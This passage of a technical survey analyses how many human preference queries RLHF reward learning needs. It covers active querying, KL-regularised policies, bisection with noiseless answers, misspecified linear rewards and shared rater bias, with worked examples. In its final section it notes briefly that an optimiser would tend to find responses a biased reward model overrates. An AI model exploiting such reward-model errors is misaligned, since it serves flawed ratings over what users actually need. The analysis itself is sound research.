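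In this setting, each task has S states, A actions and H steps, with a separate unknown reward for each action in each state at each step. The rewards share no features, so the dimension is SAH. Raters compare whole trajectories, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards along it.

Suppose first that raters always prefer the better trajectory. If the developer has to choose all comparisons in advance, the worst case requires at least HSA(SA − 1)/2 of them, because the developer must compare every two state–action pairs at every step. If each comparison can depend on earlier answers, the developer can sort the pairs instead, and the lower bound falls to order HSA log₂(SA). For S = 10, A = 5 and H = 10, choosing in advance requires at least 12,250 comparisons. Sorting 50 items takes at least log₂(50!) ≈ 214 yes-or-no answers, so sorting at all 10 steps takes at least 2,140. Adapting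 to earlier answers reduces the number of comparisons much more here than it can in the worst-case bounds for noisy comparisons, where adaptive and non-adaptive learners both need on the order of d²/ε².

Drago and colleagues prove that leaving out a single necessary comparison can make the worst-case error in the recovered reward as large as R_max, the largest reward possible. Without that comparison, the data don't determine which of two trajectories is better, and the true reward might be R_max for one and zero for the other.

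This result describes the worst case. If the two trajectories are almost equally good, the missing answer hardly matters. But error-free answers reveal only the order of the rewards, not their size, since multiplying all the rewards by 10 would leave every answer unchanged. The developer therefore can't tell whether a missing answer is important.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often raters disagree reveals the size of the difference in reward. If raters could report the exact probability of each preference, H(SA − 1) comparisons, or 490 in the example, would be enough to determine the rewards at each step up to an additive constant.

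With ordinary yes-or-no answers, the developer has to estimate these probabilities from repeated comparisons. For an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the upper bound of Drago and colleagues is of order

S⁴A⁴H log(1/δ)/(ε²v²),

up to logarithms and for rewards that aren't too large. Here v is the smallest slope of the logistic function among the comparisons used, so 1/v plays the role of κ for those comparisons alone. To make v as large as possible, the developer should sort the state–action pairs by reward and compare only neighbours.

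Suppose that the 50 state–action pairs have rewards evenly spaced between 0 and 10. If the developer compares only neighbours, whose rewards differ by about 0.2, v is close to its maximum of ¼. Adding one comparison of the best pair with the worst lowers v to 0.000045 and makes the bound about 30 million times larger. This probably exaggerates the effect, because that comparison provides only about 5,500 times less information than a comparison of neighbours.

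The developer doesn't know the order at the start, so Drago and colleagues give an algorithm that tries all the comparisons and gradually discards the one-sided ones. With suitable settings, the total stays of the same order as if the developer had known the best set of comparisons from the start.

Drago and colleagues find it counterintuitive that the most useful comparisons are those on which raters are almost evenly split, and suggest that this may be a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model. It is also partly due to their setting, where the two trajectories in each comparison differ in a single state–action pair. This means z always consists of one 1, one −1 and zeros, and only the slope can vary. When the developer can also choose how far apart two responses are in feature space, a reward difference of about 2.4 gives more information in a given direction than a near-tie does. Their algorithm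 also requires being able to construct any two trajectories for comparison, and the query counts don't include the work of producing them.

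## Assumptions that lower or raise the number of queries

The rate d²/ε² assumes that answers are noisy, that the reward is exactly linear, and that the developer wants the highest possible reward and pays nothing per query. It also allows one response to beat another by an arbitrarily small amount. Some changes to these assumptions reduce the count to a few hundred queries, while others make the target unreachable with any number of queries.

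### Asking only when the answer could change the choice

A deployed assistant doesn't have to request feedback in every round. If, for every prompt, each response is either one of the best or at least Δ worse, the algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) requests on the order of d²/Δ² comparisons in total, regardless of T.

In simplified form, the algorithm picks a baseline response at random in each round and finds the response with the highest optimistic advantage over it. Let z be the difference between their feature vectors. If √(z'V⁻¹z) is above a threshold g, a rater compares the two responses. Otherwise the algorithm uses the chosen response without a comparison.

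The optimistic advantage exceeds the true one by at most 2√β · √(z'V⁻¹z), where β is again the size of the confidence ellipsoid. A choice made without asking therefore loses at most 2√β · g. If g is slightly below Δ/(2√β), this loss is below Δ. No response has a gap between 0 and Δ, so the loss must be zero.

Each query has z'V⁻¹z above g², and the elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of these terms to about 2d times a logarithm. The algorithm therefore makes at most 2d/g² = 8dβ/Δ² queries, up to the logarithm. Since β is of order d, this limit is of order d²/Δ². Only rounds with a query can add regret, and by the same lemma the total regret is of order d²/Δ.

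With d = 100 and Δ = 0.1, d²/Δ² is one million. The guarantee therefore allows a query in every one of the first million rounds, but over a billion rounds the assistant would ask in at most one round in a thousand. These figures leave out constants, logarithms and the one-sidedness of comparisons. In the proof by Ji and colleagues, β contains the square of the curvature constant κ, so κ = 10 raises the count to 100 million.

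The algorithm also needs to know Δ in advance. If the developer sets it to 0.1 and some response is only 0.05 worse than the best, the assistant may stop asking for feedback while it still chooses that response. It loses 0.05 in every such round, and no later feedback corrects the mistake. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values of Δ. Their regret counts only the chosen response and not the random baseline, which makes up half of what users see if they are shown both.

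An earlier algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues (2023) also uses a gap, but Ji and colleagues put its query count at A³d²/Δ², where A is the number of responses to choose from. With 16 responses, the A³ factor is 4,096.

#### Without a minimum gap

*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) doesn't assume a gap. Its algorithm draws two reward models from a Gaussian distribution around the current estimate and requests a comparison only if their expected disagreement exceeds a threshold. For a linear model, this expected disagreement is proportional to √(z'V⁻¹z), so the rule resembles the previous one. It's easier to apply to other models because it needs only a way to draw plausible reward functions.

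With a threshold of T^(−b), for b up to ½, Wu and Sun's bounds grow like T^(1−b) for regret and T^(2b) for the number of queries, leaving out all other factors. Over a million rounds, b = ¼ gives regret of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000, with on the order of 1,000 queries. Raising b to ½ lowers regret to order √T, or 1,000, but requires a query in every round. The omitted factors are large, and include a d⁴ in the bound on queries that Wu and Sun say may be loose.

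Sekhari and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve this trade-off between the powers of T. Two actions whose rewards differ by T^(−b) illustrate why. Telling them apart takes on the order of T^(2b) queries, and a learner that can't do so loses T^(−b) per round, or T^(1−b) in total. This is compatible with Ji and colleagues' result because they hold Δ fixed as T grows. When Δ = T^(−b), their 1/Δ² is also T^(2b).

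#### Experiments with fewer labels

Ji and colleagues adapted their idea to a language model with 7 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their version, a human labels a pair of responses only when the model's estimated reward difference between them is small. Otherwise, the model trains on its own prediction, called a pseudo-label.

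In a 2024 result, a model trained by selective asking with 32,000 labels averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.66 for ordinary DPO with 62,000 labels. This is weak evidence for selective asking. Ordinary DPO had already reached 58.60 after 35,700 labels, so the remaining labels added only 0.06 points. The selective version also did worse on three of the six benchmarks, and without its large gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, its average would have been lower than ordinary DPO's.

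When Ji and colleagues removed the pseudo-labels, the selective version scored at most 58.50 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. That is slightly below ordinary DPO with fewer labels, so the gain seems to come from the pseudo-labels rather than the choice of questions. The selection rule also differs from the one in the theorem, and Ji and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover it. It picks comparisons in which the model gives the two responses similar scores, whether or not the estimated difference is uncertain.

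Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose queries by how much they increase the determinant of V. Raters compare whole trajectories from a task with many steps. The algorithm collects unlabelled pairs of trajectories until labelling them all would multiply the determinant by a fixed factor. It then selects from these pairs greedily, with repeats allowed, and stops once the selection raises the determinant as much as labelling every pair once would.

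Suppose V starts as the identity matrix in two dimensions, and a batch of 100 pairs has 50 feature differences equal to (1, 0), 48 equal to (0, 0.1) and 2 equal to (0, 1). Labelling all 100 pairs would give V a determinant of 51 × 3.48, or about 177. The algorithm reaches that determinant with 25 labels by asking about (1, 0) and (0, 1) about a dozen times each. Different raters should answer the repeated queries, because the answers have to be independent.

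Schlaginhaufen and colleagues don't prove that this reduces the number of queries in the worst case, and they note that the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues rules out such a reduction for regret of order √T. A simpler version of their algorithm, which labels every pair, takes on the order of κd³/ε² rounds to find a policy within ε of the best. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, with preferences computed from the task's reward, the selective version reached the highest performance with significantly fewer queries. The task is small and the answers are synthetic, so the saving may not carry over to human ratings of text.

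### A query count that doesn't depend on the target accuracy

Kong and Yang make a seemingly stronger claim in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*. For a task with H steps, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best, for any ε above zero, using on the order of Hd²/Δ² queries. The tolerance ε doesn't appear in this count.

In this setting, every action is either good, with reward 1, or bad, with reward 0. A rater gives the correct verdict with probability above ½ + Δ, so Δ here measures the rater's reliability, not the gap between two actions. Once the learner has estimated the probability of a "good" verdict to within Δ for every action, it can round each estimate to 1 or 0. The rounded rewards are exactly right, so further queries can't improve them.

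For d = 100 and a single step, d²/Δ² is about 110,000 if raters are right 80% of the time and 4 million if they are right 55% of the time. The learner can choose all these queries in one batch, because the choice depends only on the features. It still has to explore its environment to learn what its actions do, which takes a number of unlabelled episodes that grows like 1/ε². In a small simulation by Kong and Yang, finding a policy within 0.02 of the best took about 70 queries, compared with about 200 for a learner that didn't select its queries.

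The assumption of a margin Δ is plausible when a question has a clear answer, such as whether a robot landed its backflip, but it can't hold for a quality that varies continuously. If the probability of a "good" verdict is linear on the unit ball, and is above ½ for some actions and below ½ for others, it equals ½ for some action in between. The assumption therefore requires a set of actions with no borderline cases.

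### A price for each query

When labels cost money, asking less can be worthwhile even though it makes the reward model worse. Suppose a query costs c, measured in units of reward. The developer buys N queries and then uses the recommended actions for T rounds, losing about d/√N per round in the worst case. The total cost is

cN + Td/√N.

The total cost is smallest at N = (Td/(2c))^(2/3) queries, where it equals 3cN, or about 1.9 c^(1/3)(dT)^(2/3). With d = 100, T = 1,000,000 and c = 1, the optimum is about 136,000 queries, for a total cost of about 407,000. The rate T^(2/3) lies between the √T of a learner with free feedback in every round and the T of a learner that makes no queries.

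When c is below d/(2√T), which is 0.05 here, the formula gives more queries than there are rounds. If feedback is available only once per round, the assistant should then ask in every round.

The trade-off found by Sekhari and colleagues shows that T^(2/3) can't be improved in the worst case. Regret of order T^(1−b) requires on the order of T^(2b) queries. With a fixed price per query, the larger of these two terms is smallest at b = ⅓, where both are of order T^(2/3). According to Ji and colleagues, Tucker and colleagues (2023) obtained the same exponent for ordinary bandits in which the learner pays to observe a reward.

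On easier problems, the cost grows more slowly with T. For the unit ball with ‖θ‖ = 1 and noise of variance 1, we can reuse the earlier calculation for a learner that explores and then commits, replacing the reward lost per exploratory query with c. The lowest total cost is then about d√(2cT), or 141,000 in the same example, with about 71,000 queries. With a known minimum gap, the number of queries eventually stops growing with T. A developer who expects a strong signal should therefore buy fewer labels than the worst-case formula gives.

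### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually don't maximise the reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, typically the language model before this stage of training. A policy π gives the probability of each response to a prompt, and the aim is to maximise

expected reward − τ · KL(π, π₀),

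where a larger τ means a stronger penalty. The best policy has a simple form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/τ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Even the best response usually gets a probability below 1.

#### Why small errors cost less

With an estimated reward in place of the true one, the same formula gives a slightly different policy. Its loss relative to the best policy, penalty included, is exactly τ times the KL divergence between the two. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, show that this is at most 1/τ times the mean squared error of the estimated reward. (They take the mean over a policy that lies between the estimated and the true optimum.)

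Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, with τ = 1. If the estimated reward difference is 0.2, the policy chooses one response 55% of the time instead of 50%, and the loss is about 0.005. Halving the error divides the loss by four. Without the penalty, the learner would always pick the response with the higher estimated reward. If one response were truly better by 0.1, an error of 0.2 could then make the learner choose the other and lose the full 0.1.

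Because the loss depends on the squared error, the learner needs an error of only about √(τε) to bring the loss down to ε. The mean squared error of a linear model after N ratings is about σ²d/N, so the number of ratings is

N ≈ σ²d/(τε),

which grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². This assumes that the ratings come from roughly the same distribution as the responses of the final policy.

Zhao and colleagues meet that condition in two stages. The learner first collects ratings of responses from the reference policy until the error in its reward estimate is below about τ for every response. The policy computed from this estimate then gives each response a probability within a constant factor of its ideal probability. In the second stage, the learner collects ratings of responses from this intermediate policy and refits the reward.

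For a linear reward and a reference policy that covers the feature space as well as possible, the first stage takes on the order of d²/τ² ratings and the second takes d/(τε), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100, τ = 1 and ε = 0.001, these rates equal 10,000 and 100,000, while d²/ε² is 10 billion. A reference policy that rarely produces some kinds of response makes the first stage longer but doesn't change the rate of the second. When the queries are comparisons instead of ratings, both stages grow by a factor exponential in the range of the rewards, for the same reason that κ appeared earlier.

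#### Exploration without planning

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the penalty also makes deliberate exploration unnecessary. Their algorithm always uses the policy that is optimal for the current estimate, with no bonus for uncertainty, and compares that policy's responses with the reference policy's. Its regret, including the penalty, grows only as log T.

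After t comparisons the squared error is of order d/t, so the loss in that round is of order d/(τt). Summing this over T rounds produces the logarithm in (d/τ) log T. Without a penalty, a greedy learner can settle on C in the toy example and never learn whether A is better than B. With the penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, every policy the learner might use gives each response at least e^(−1/τ) times its reference probability, so all responses keep appearing in the data.

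The regret bound of Wu and colleagues contains the factor e^(1/τ), which is about 2.7 for τ = 1 but about 22,000 for τ = 0.1, so the bound gives little information when the penalty is weak. For data collected in advance, the number of comparisons their result requires rises by a factor of about 15,000 as τ falls from 1 to 0.2. They cite a 2025 result by Zhao and colleagues that also has log T regret but avoids this exponential factor by using optimistic estimates.

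Wu and colleagues compared greedy and optimistic algorithms in simulations with six actions and τ = 1. Regret grew at nearly the same rate for both but was slightly higher for the greedy algorithm. Their theorems also cover preferences that no reward function can represent, such as cycles in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

#### Why the √T bound still holds

The √T bound compares the learner with the best action, while penalised regret compares it with a policy that sometimes chooses worse responses by design. Suppose one of two responses is better by 1, the reference policy chooses each half the time, and τ = 1. The best penalised policy picks the better response 73% of the time. It has no penalised regret, but over a million rounds it collects about 269,000 less reward than a policy that always picks the better response.

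To reduce this shortfall, the developer has to weaken the penalty. With K responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, the best penalised policy loses at most τ log K per round in ordinary reward. Over T rounds, the shortfall and the penalised regret together are roughly

τT log K + (d/τ) log T.

The best τ is √(d log T/(T log K)), which gives a total of order √(dT log K log T). This matches the known worst-case rate for K actions up to a logarithmic factor. With d = 100, K = 16 and T = 1,000,000, the best τ is about 0.02.

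Zhao and colleagues prove the corresponding lower bound on the number of queries. Apart from a factor for the size of the class of reward functions, it is of order

min(1/(τε), 1/ε²)

for small ε and τ below ¼. The two terms are equal when τ = ε. Once τ falls below ε, the count is of order 1/ε² again, because the policy now responds so sharply to the estimated reward that a small error can reverse its choice.

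The lower count is therefore useful to a developer who wants the penalised policy, for example because the reward model is unreliable far from the reference policy. If the penalty is there only to stabilise training and the developer cares only about the reward, the lower count is too low.

### Answers without noise

If ratings were exact, the minimum of d queries would also be enough for any tolerance ε, because the learner could solve d equations for the d weights.

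Exact yes-or-no answers carry less information, since N of them can distinguish at most 2^N cases. If the action set is the unit ball and ‖θ‖ = 1, a recommended action on the surface has a loss below ε only when θ lies in a small cap of the sphere, so the learner has to identify one cap among many. For d = 100, counting the caps gives a lower bound of about 120 answers for a loss of 0.1 and 445 for a loss of 0.001.

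Bisection comes reasonably close. In the toy example, θ₂/θ₁ is ½. A rater who compares (r, 0) with (0, 1) prefers the first exactly when r is above ½, so each answer halves the interval that contains the ratio. In d dimensions, the learner can use about 2d comparisons to find the sign of every weight and then the largest weight. It can then locate the other weights relative to the largest by bisection. For d = 100, this takes about 600 answers for a loss of 0.1 and 900 for a loss of 0.001. The total is of order d log(1/ε), up to a logarithm of d. With noisy ratings, the learner that spread its queries evenly needed about 90,000 of them for a loss of 0.1.

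This advantage remains when raters make occasional mistakes. If every rater errs 10% of the time on every question, the majority of 15 independent answers is wrong about once in 30,000 questions. Asking 900 questions this way would take 13,500 answers, with a 3% chance that any majority is wrong.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, bisection leads to questions whose options are nearly tied, and each of these can take more than 100,000 answers to settle. The 1/ε² factor in the usual rate therefore comes mainly from noise on close questions. Kong and Yang's margin assumption removes this factor by excluding those questions.

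Bisection also requires the developer to produce responses with almost any chosen combination of features. For text, this is much harder than picking pairs from a list.

### A reward that is not quite linear

All the query counts for linear rewards assume that some θ gives every expected reward exactly. If none does, the misspecification m is the most that the best linear function can be off for any response. Even if m is small, least squares can add up the errors of many responses.

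Suppose d = 100, m = 0.05, and the developer rates only the 100 unit vectors e₁ to e₁₀₀, each very many times. If the true reward of each is 0.05 above the linear function, the fitted model overestimates each weight by 0.05. For the action (0.1, …, 0.1), which also has length 1, these errors add up to 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. That is ten times m, and more ratings of the same actions don't reduce it. If the errors had random signs, the total would typically be only about 0.05.

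By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the systematic error in the prediction for x is at most m√(x'Λ⁻¹x) for any design. A G-optimal design limits this error to m√d for every action on the list. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2020) uses this argument to show that a learner can always find an action with a loss of order m√d after checking a few actions.

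With d = 100, m = 0.05 and σ = 1, the random part of a prediction error falls to 0.5 after 400 well-spread ratings. Beyond a few thousand ratings, the systematic part may be larger than the random part, and the 210,000 queries needed for an error of 0.1 on 1,000 listed actions no longer guarantee that error. For d = 4,096, m√d is 3.2, so the guarantee is useless if rewards lie between −1 and 1. Adding features to reduce m also increases d, so doubling the number of features improves this guarantee only if m falls by more than a factor of √2.

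#### The response that looks like all the others

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du et al., 2020) gives a construction showing that a cleverer method can't remove most of this error. In high dimensions, a huge number of unit vectors can be nearly at right angles to each other. The construction makes one of them the hidden best action, with reward h, and gives all the others a reward of exactly zero. If θ is h times the hidden vector, the linear function predicts h for the hidden action and almost zero for the others, so it is nearly correct everywhere.

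Rating any other action returns zero whichever action is hidden. Even with exact ratings, the learner can only try the actions one by one, and on average it has to try half of them. For K actions, h can be about

m√d/(2√log K).

For d = 4,096, a misspecification m of 0.05 and a million responses, h is about 0.43, so one response could be better than all the others by more than eight times m. Finding it would take about half a million queries. To guarantee a loss below s times m, a learner may need on the order of exp(d/(4s²)) queries.

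In lower dimensions, the construction is less damaging. With d = 100 and m = 0.05, h is only about 0.1 for 1,000 actions. It reaches the full 0.5 for a set of 200 actions, consisting of the 100 standard basis vectors and 100 vectors that have an inner product of ±0.1 with each basis vector. But a learner needs 100 queries in 100 dimensions even when the reward is exactly linear, so searching 200 actions is not much worse.

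Real approximation errors are unlikely to hide a single excellent response so perfectly. The construction does show that overestimates are much easier to correct than underestimates. A response that the model overestimates will probably appear among the top candidates, which a developer can rate directly. With σ = 1, rating 100 candidates 100 times each takes 10,000 queries and estimates each reward to within about 0.1. An excellent response that the model underestimates may never be among the candidates rated.

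#### Bias on a fraction of the prompts

Raters may also share a bias that affects only some prompts, such as those where a confident answer sounds better than a correct one. Suppose this bias shifts the ratings on a share q of the queries by up to B. The same use of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the resulting prediction error to B√(qd) under a G-optimal design. With d = 100, q = 5% and B = 0.5, this limit is about 1.1, even though the root-mean-square bias over all queries is at most about 0.11.

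The limit can be reached. If raters rate the 100 unit vectors equally often and overrate five of them by 0.5, the model overestimates the five corresponding weights by the same amount. A response of length 1 that combines those five features equally then scores 1.1 too high. An optimiser would tend to find such a response, and rating it directly might not reveal the mistake if the raters have the same bias about it.

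The number of queries needed to discover the bias depends on how much information the biased answers still contain. Suppose two reward functions differ only on a share q of the prompts. If the bias makes raters give the same answers under both, the KL divergence is zero after any number of queries, and no algorithm can tell the two functions apart, even with a list of the affected prompts. The developer then needs another source of information, such as experts who don't share the bias or a test of whether the answers are true.

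If the bias hides only part of the difference and leaves a mean difference of s in the ratings, N queries on random prompts give a KL divergence of Nqs²/(2σ²). By the earlier rule of thumb, the two reward functions become distinguishable after about 8σ²/(qs²) queries. With q = 5%, s = 0.1 and σ = 1, the developer needs about 16,000 queries, or 800 if the developer knows which prompts are affected and queries only those. This calculation compares only two reward functions. If many patterns of bias are possible, the developer would also have to find the affected prompts, and could have to check prompts one by one if the features capture nothing that the affected ones have in common.
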